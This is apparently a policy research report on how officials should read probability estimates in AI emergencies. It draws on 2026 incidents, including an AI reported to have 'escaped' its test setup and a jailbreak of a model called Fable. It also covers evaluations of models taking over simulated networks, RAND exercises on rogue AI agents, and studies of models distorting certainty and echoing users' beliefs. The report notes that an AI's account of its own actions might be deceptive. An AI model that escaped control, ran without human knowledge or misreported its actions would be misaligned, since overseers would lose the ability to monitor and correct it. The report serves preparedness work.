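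Anthropic's description of its own cases is closer to a system that kept working on its task in the wrong place, which calls for an urgent check of how every company isolates its tests. A minister who heard in July that an AI had "escaped" might instead have pictured a system trying to get free, which might justify shutting models down. Anthropic's account may not fit OpenAI's case, which METR has investigated separately.

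CISA's former head proposes a weekly council of AI companies and security officials to identify the most dangerous plausible explanation of recent signals and set out the evidence for and against it. Such a council might have linked the incidents sooner. But KGB headquarters also told its officers to look for signs of the worst case, and they found some. The council would be less likely to make the same mistake if it also had to give each explanation a probability, including the mundane ones.

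### What a minister could learn from a risk report

Developers and outside evaluators also publish risk assessments that they have months to prepare. These are more careful than the June warnings, but it can still be hard to find a usable probability in them.

On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), about its hardest simulated company network. The two OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed, and the newer one typically needed $168 of computing. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

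The test showed that the ability exists and is cheap, but not how likely criminals are to get past the safeguards or beat a defended network. The chance of a real attack depends on both, though a hurried minister might hear the result as a 100% chance of a break-in. Such results also go out of date quickly. In April, the best model had only just managed to take over the institute's small, weakly defended test network.

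METR examined how fast Anthropic's models are improving, because AI now does much of the research that goes into the next model. Its staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main index gave an estimate of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

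This is a good way to report an uncertain number, because a minister can tell from it that progress has very probably sped up and that nobody knows exactly how much. But outsiders cannot check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Publishing that evidence might not settle the matter, because much of it was open to several interpretations.

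Four days later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, restated METR's range as a confidence interval, "CI ~1.3x-3x". METR had made the looser claim that figures near either end would not surprise it. Mowshowitz kept the warning about wide uncertainty.

Anthropic's August risk report shows how a threshold can hide information. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording would also fit a figure of 1.1, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

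Readers can also confuse the total speedup in progress with the part caused by AI. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration it found in the autumn. If the pace of progress had doubled, AI alone would therefore have made it about 1.8 times as fast, so the pace could have doubled even though AI alone had not yet doubled it.

METR is less precise about danger than about speed. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but called it "plausible" that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. The summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI agents inside the leading companies "plausibly" had the ability and motive to start running on a small scale without human knowledge. A minister could read "plausible" as 5% and do nothing, or as 50% and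 demand immediate inspections.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Acting on an expectation is sensible, because a company that waits for proof may act too late. But the statement is a forecast with no probability or date, and a minister who heard only that Anthropic had "met the threshold" would think the acceleration had already been measured.

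### Experts with something to sell

The people who knew most about each of these models worked for the company selling it. Officials could suspect Anthropic of advertising when it warned about Mythos Preview in April, and of protecting its revenue when it played down the jailbreak in June. But if they had dismissed both statements, they would have ignored their best-informed source.

One way to judge whether a warning is sincere is to look at what the person giving it stands to lose. The CIA's director made a similar argument in 1984 about the trucks that the Soviet army kept back from the harvest. Anthropic gave up sales by withholding Mythos Preview, which suggests that it believed its own warning, although scarcity can also attract customers. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and would have been hurt by any damage to it, so Jassy was probably sincere. His sincerity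 doesn't make the jailbreak more serious, because he could still have misjudged what the finding meant. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice about security risks and that it keeps the details private.

Anthropic says the redactions in METR's assessment protect information that could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable concern, but it leaves the company deciding which evidence about itself the public can see. METR took no payment for the work, though it used free access to Anthropic's models and will need the company's cooperation again. Even so, in May METR judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because a survey the company relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk.

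Governments can rely less on companies by employing their own testers, as Britain does at the AI Security Institute. The US equivalent is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but the public knows about its work in June only from the two sides of the dispute. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first changes to Fable as inadequate. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts may be true, since strong safeguards can still have a gap that officials want closed. Neither the official nor Anthropic reported how likely the testers thought a serious attack had been.

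## Exercises and tests of language models as advisers

Governments can practise for an AI emergency with tabletop exercises. Participants play members of a government dealing with an invented crisis, while researchers note what they ask for and recommend. Researchers have also begun to test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because officials may use them to summarise reports or draft briefings.

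### Rehearsals

By October 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, had run 52 two-hour exercises on nine AI crises with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders, according to Girven. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four of them, in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers. They first learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems, which had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the scenario, they heard that AI agents acting on their own had carried it out and were spreading around the world.

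The advice depended on who participants thought was responsible.

| Suspected attacker | What participants wanted to do |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| AI agents acting on their own | Work quickly with China to lock down networks |

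A government that has just confronted China cannot easily ask for its help, so participants wanted a fast way to trace such attacks. But a leader may have to choose before anyone has traced the attack. Suppose confronting China would do 100 units of harm if it didn't launch the attack, and cooperating with it would do 20 if it did. Confrontation is then better only if the chance that China was responsible is above 83%, so "probably China" would not be enough to justify it.

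Participants also looked for steps that would help no matter who the attacker was, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be infected. Like the shelters in the border town, these steps make it less urgent to get the estimate right.

Participants in the exercise heard first that nobody knew the culprit and then that officials had confirmed it, so the exercise did not test how people act on a probability such as 70%. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts and only 17 were current or former officials.

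*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The officials spent time debating whether this was a national crisis or a routine problem because nobody had set a threshold beforehand. They had no independent way to judge how dangerous the model was, so they had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them.

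These sessions also came closest to a finding about communication. Officials thought that specific, practical information for the organisations most at risk was more useful than a broad warning or silence. Their opinion deserves attention because they might have to send such warnings, but nobody measured how recipients would react to each kind of message.

In another RAND exercise, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had to respond to "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which in turn depended on how each of them defined it. Two ministers could both accept a 70% chance that a rival had built AGI while picturing different machines, much as Madarame and the politicians understood "recriticality" differently.

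The largest series had 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject specialists. In Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, they faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. They listed better biological surveillance and early warning as their top need. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025. The resulting report, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to start assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately.

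The main findings of all these exercises are about decisions, capabilities and plans, and none of the exercises tested how to word an estimate. RAND's format would suit such a test. Organisers could give half of the groups an estimate in words and the other half the same estimate in numbers. Four runs would be too few, because even if the wording had no effect, both word groups would favour force more than both number groups one time in six. With six runs, three of each kind, the chance of such a split would fall to one in twenty. RAND ran each of its scenarios about six times on average.

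### Plans on paper

Policy studies mostly recommend plans. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) works through three written scenarios and recommends hotlines, drills and triggers for the US government. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) concludes that governments and developers have no common definition of "loss of control", no agreed warning signs and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the British policy institute Chatham House, draws on the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19. It recommends that governments define triggers for emergency powers, set up back-channels between rivals, and plan how to explain a crisis without causing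 panic or blaming the wrong party.

Agreed triggers would spare ministers the argument that the European officials had. But in the first hours officials will have only a probability, so a trigger such as "an AI system has escaped human control" would also need to state how likely the event has to be. The threshold could be low for steps that cause little disruption, perhaps 5% for calling ministers together, and much higher for shutting down a service that hospitals use.

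*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares official rules and does not include an exercise. China's 2025 guidelines for generative AI services sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and divide the response into four phases, from prevention to recovery. A severity level doesn't show how likely an incident is, since a rumoured disaster and a confirmed one might both belong at the top level. Zhang and colleagues want China to also make developers commit in advance to safety measures that take effect when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability.

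Several governments also set deadlines for reporting incidents. California gives developers 24 hours to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents. The European Union's voluntary code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. In June 2026 the US government ordered the models withdrawn about a day after hearing of the Fable jailbreak. If a government acts that quickly, a company could meet most of these deadlines and still report after ministers had decided what to do.

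### How language models use probability words

A model that summarises an analyst's report has to interpret "unlikely" as the analyst meant it. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn eleven expressions into percentages, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and their percentages were mostly close to people's. "Possible" caused the most trouble, as it has since Kent's day, with the models averaging about 51% and people about 37%.

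The models tended to give probability words higher numbers than people do, except for fixed points such as "impossible" and "even chance". If they use the words the same way when they write, a reader will underestimate a danger that a model calls "unlikely". The gap was modest, though, and smaller than the differences surveys find between human readers.

The researchers also tested whether each model's answers were consistent. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word meant.

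| Model | Average difference between the first number and the second |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 points |

The two weakest models in the table did worse than a model that always answered 50, which would be wrong by 25 points on average. The best models were accurate enough for most purposes, though an error of 5 points could still push an 8% estimate over a 10% threshold. Officials need to know which model drafted a summary, since a small, cheap one may distort probabilities that a large one would preserve.

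Petridis and colleagues presented the words alone. They cite an earlier experiment in which models gave the same word a higher probability when it described a statement they took to be true, an effect much larger than the one in people. A model summarising an analyst's judgment might therefore mix in its own. (A starker figure, in USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026), is that chatbots mean 80% by "likely" while people hear 65%. But the research behind it, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested models as old as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

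Models also change how certain a text sounds when they rewrite it. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase or simplify single sentences from scientific findings and chest X-ray reports. In one case, a radiologist had listed lung disease as a possible cause of what the X-ray showed, but the model's version stated that it was the cause. Between 12.5% and 75% of the rewritten sentences were more or less certain than the originals, depending on the model and the task. Most models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

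The changes to the medical sentences built up over repeated paraphrases. A Claude 4.5 model had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A crisis report might easily pass through an agency, a ministry and a private office before it reaches a leader. If each used a model to shorten it, "may" could become "is" without anyone deciding to change it. Instructions to the models reduced the problem but did not remove it.

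Many of these changes were subtle, and the people Belem and colleagues recruited often disagreed about which of two sentences sounded more certain. People inflate findings too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research which found that media outlets inflate about 30% of scientific findings. Their study shows that somebody should compare a model's summary with the original, but not that a model is worse than a hurried assistant.

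A model's answers may also shift toward the view of the person using it. Belem and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models matched their answers to users' beliefs instead of the evidence. Those models are now old, and the newer tests described here do not measure how far a model would do this for a minister. Even so, a minister who suspects China can easily take precautions, by having someone else put the question to the model without mentioning the suspicion and by asking for the best case against that suspicion.

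### How good their forecasts are

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems had probably matched the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The institute had projected in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that this would happen about four months later.

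Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute compared new AI systems with forecasts that people made in 2024. The objection is fair, but it does not apply to the live contest in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems there by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be luck. The professionals' lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

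The choice of system still matters a lot. A team of all 274 AI systems in the contest lost to the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals ranked above every individual system. These scores combine calibration with discrimination, so they don't show how well calibrated the AI systems are.

Forecasters would also have less help in a crisis than they do on routine questions. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, examined ForecastBench questions that came with a prediction-market price and found that no forecaster, human or AI, had clearly beaten the price. In the first hours of an AI emergency, there may be no market on who is responsible, or only one with a few traders guessing from the news.

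Leaders also need forecasts of what would happen if they acted. Alexander lists such conditional forecasts among the abilities that researchers have not yet shown AI systems to have. Before ordering Fable's withdrawal, officials needed to know how much the order would reduce the chance of an attack. An excellent record of forecasting elections and share prices does not establish that an AI system can estimate that reduction.

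### Advice in simulated crises

A model that advises on a crisis should at least give the same advice when asked the same question twice. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 nuclear scenarios, about half of them on whether to escalate a conflict. They varied which country the model was advising, asked each question five times and shuffled the order of the options.

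A model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of the questions about escalation. On 24% of the escalation questions, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Google's Gemini did this least often, at 13%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek most often, at 42%. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in two runs out of five, an official who asks once has a 40% chance of receiving that advice and can't tell from that answer that the model might answer differently if asked again.

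The advice also depended on which country the models were advising. They recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Three of the eight models recommended nuclear options more often after the researchers added that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. DeepSeek's rate rose most, by 8 percentage points. An aide who describes a situation dramatically could therefore get more drastic advice, although a real threat to a country's survival is a reason for stronger measures.

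Every model recommended actual nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. Models behaved more aggressively in the simulation described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), where three of them played national leaders on opposing sides of a nuclear crisis. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and no model gave in or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence. In Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, by contrast, "no escalation" was a listed option, and Gemini chose it 58% of the time. A model's behavior in a crisis seems to depend heavily on its role and the options it is given.

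The tests show that a single answer from a model is a poor guide to what it would usually recommend. Neither result shows that models are worse advisers than people. Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, and experts might disagree with each other just as often. The list of options in their study also left out gathering more information, which is often the best advice.

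### Misled by true reports

An adviser also has to judge what the evidence supports. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models accurate social media posts about real events, such as the siege of a café in Sydney. Together, the posts suggested a claim that none of them established. One model read that somebody had counted 13 people and concluded that there were 13 hostages.

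Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of these unsupported claims, often with high confidence. Acceptance stayed above 50% even with a majority vote among five copies of a model, or with another model reviewing their reasoning. The researchers had arranged the posts to mislead, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. But the experiment is a good reason not to treat agreement between AI systems as confirmation.

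### Known failures in an AI emergency

The failures in earlier crises did not depend on nuclear missiles or viruses, so they could also happen in an AI emergency. The evidence for this is uneven. The middle column of the table lists what researchers have shown or what has already happened, and the last column is inference.

| Known failure | What the evidence shows | What could follow in an AI emergency |
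|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | People read the same phrase very differently, and in June 2026 "jailbroken" covered both minor and serious claims | Ministers withdraw a model over a small fault or leave a dangerous one running; a company chooses the vaguest word that is still true |
| Unseen evidence taken as absent | McNamara inferred too much from the failure to find warheads in Cuba | Investigators find no more copies of a rogue AI agent, and ministers assume there are none |
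| Indicators that confirm themselves | Under Operation RYaN, KGB officers had to report signs of attack even when they doubted them | An order to report odd AI behaviour produces a pile of reports, which then seem to justify the order |
| Likelihood confused with confidence | In 2025 US officials used "low confidence" to dismiss an estimate of bomb damage in Iran | Ministers dismiss an early, low-confidence warning about an AI system as improbable |
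| Leaked preliminary estimates | The Iran estimate leaked within days, and officials then argued about loyalty | A first guess at the culprit leaks, and the government feels it has to defend or punish it |
| Worst cases that dull attention | British ministers knew the worst case for Covid-19 but did not grasp the level of risk | After years of general warnings about AI, ministers overlook a specific one |
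| Forged or flooding evidence | Models accepted unsupported claims from accurate posts in a simulated feed | An attacker plants reports to shift the blame, or sends so many that analysts miss the real ones |

The second failure could be worse with software than it was with warheads, because copies of software are easier to hide. A minister who hears "we found no copies" needs to ask how much of the network anyone has searched. Investigators should also give little weight to an AI system's account of what it did, since it might be deceptive.

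AI could make self-confirming indicators more persuasive, because one model can produce many reports that look independent. If five offices use the same model to summarise the same posts, their reports may provide no more evidence than a single report would, like those of KGB stations answering the same telegram.

Confusing likelihood with confidence would do the most damage in the first few hours, when confidence in almost every estimate is low. Investigators might write that an AI agent is "likely" to be responsible and that they have "low confidence" in that judgment. A company that wants to keep its model online could quote only the "low confidence", as the White House did with the report on Iran. This is an inference, but companies and officials already brief journalists while they argue over a model, as they did in the June dispute.

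A leak would be harder to correct if the government had a stake in the answer. In the European exercises, the state had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the developer meant admitting a failure. A government in that position might keep defending an early estimate that cleared the developer, long after the evidence had changed.

Kent feared that readers would tire of endless worst cases, and the new reporting rules could produce more of them. It would help to give specific information to the people most exposed, as the European officials suggested. A hospital can't act on "AI could cause a catastrophe", but it would have a reason to install the patch tonight if it were told "There is about one chance in ten that attackers will use this flaw in your software this week."

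An attacker can delay a response by flooding a team with fake reports, even if no one believes them. Suppose a team can check 50 reports a day, chosen at random, and five of the 100 that arrive each day matter. The team will find about half of the important ones. If an attacker adds 900 plausible fakes a day, the team will find, on average, one important report every four days. Language models make such fakes easy to write. Participants in RAND's exercise raised the related possibility that a rogue AI agent had compromised the telephone and data networks, leaving officials unable to trust even a message from a colleague.

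### Where AI could help

Checking is the most promising use of language models, because speed matters and a person can often verify the result. In a dispute like the one over Fable, AI agents could compare the model with an older one while ministers were still being briefed, and engineers could inspect the output.

AI can also check whether a conclusion has any support. Hu and colleagues built a tool that looks for direct evidence of a claim in each post and warns the model when it finds none. The tool improved the accuracy of four models' judgments by 5.6 to 29 percentage points. Analysts could use a similar tool on a draft briefing to separate what the reports establish from what someone has inferred by combining them. It might wrongly flag a sound conclusion that depends on several reports, so an analyst would still have to check the flagged conclusions.

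A model could also check for changes in wording. Belem and colleagues scored the rewritten sentences by having another model compare their certainty with that of the originals, and its judgments matched the average human view better than a typical individual's did. An office could run the same comparison whenever someone shortens a report and flag any sentence in which "may" has become "is", because a reader with ten minutes is unlikely to go back to the original.

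AI systems can give a leader a quick second opinion on the odds. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. Officials could now ask several different systems the same question many times and see how much the answers vary. If they range from 10% to 70%, the leader learns that the question is hard, which would not have been clear from a single fluent answer. If they are all near 30%, the systems may still be missing the same thing, and someone should find out what evidence they used before a minister relies on the figure.
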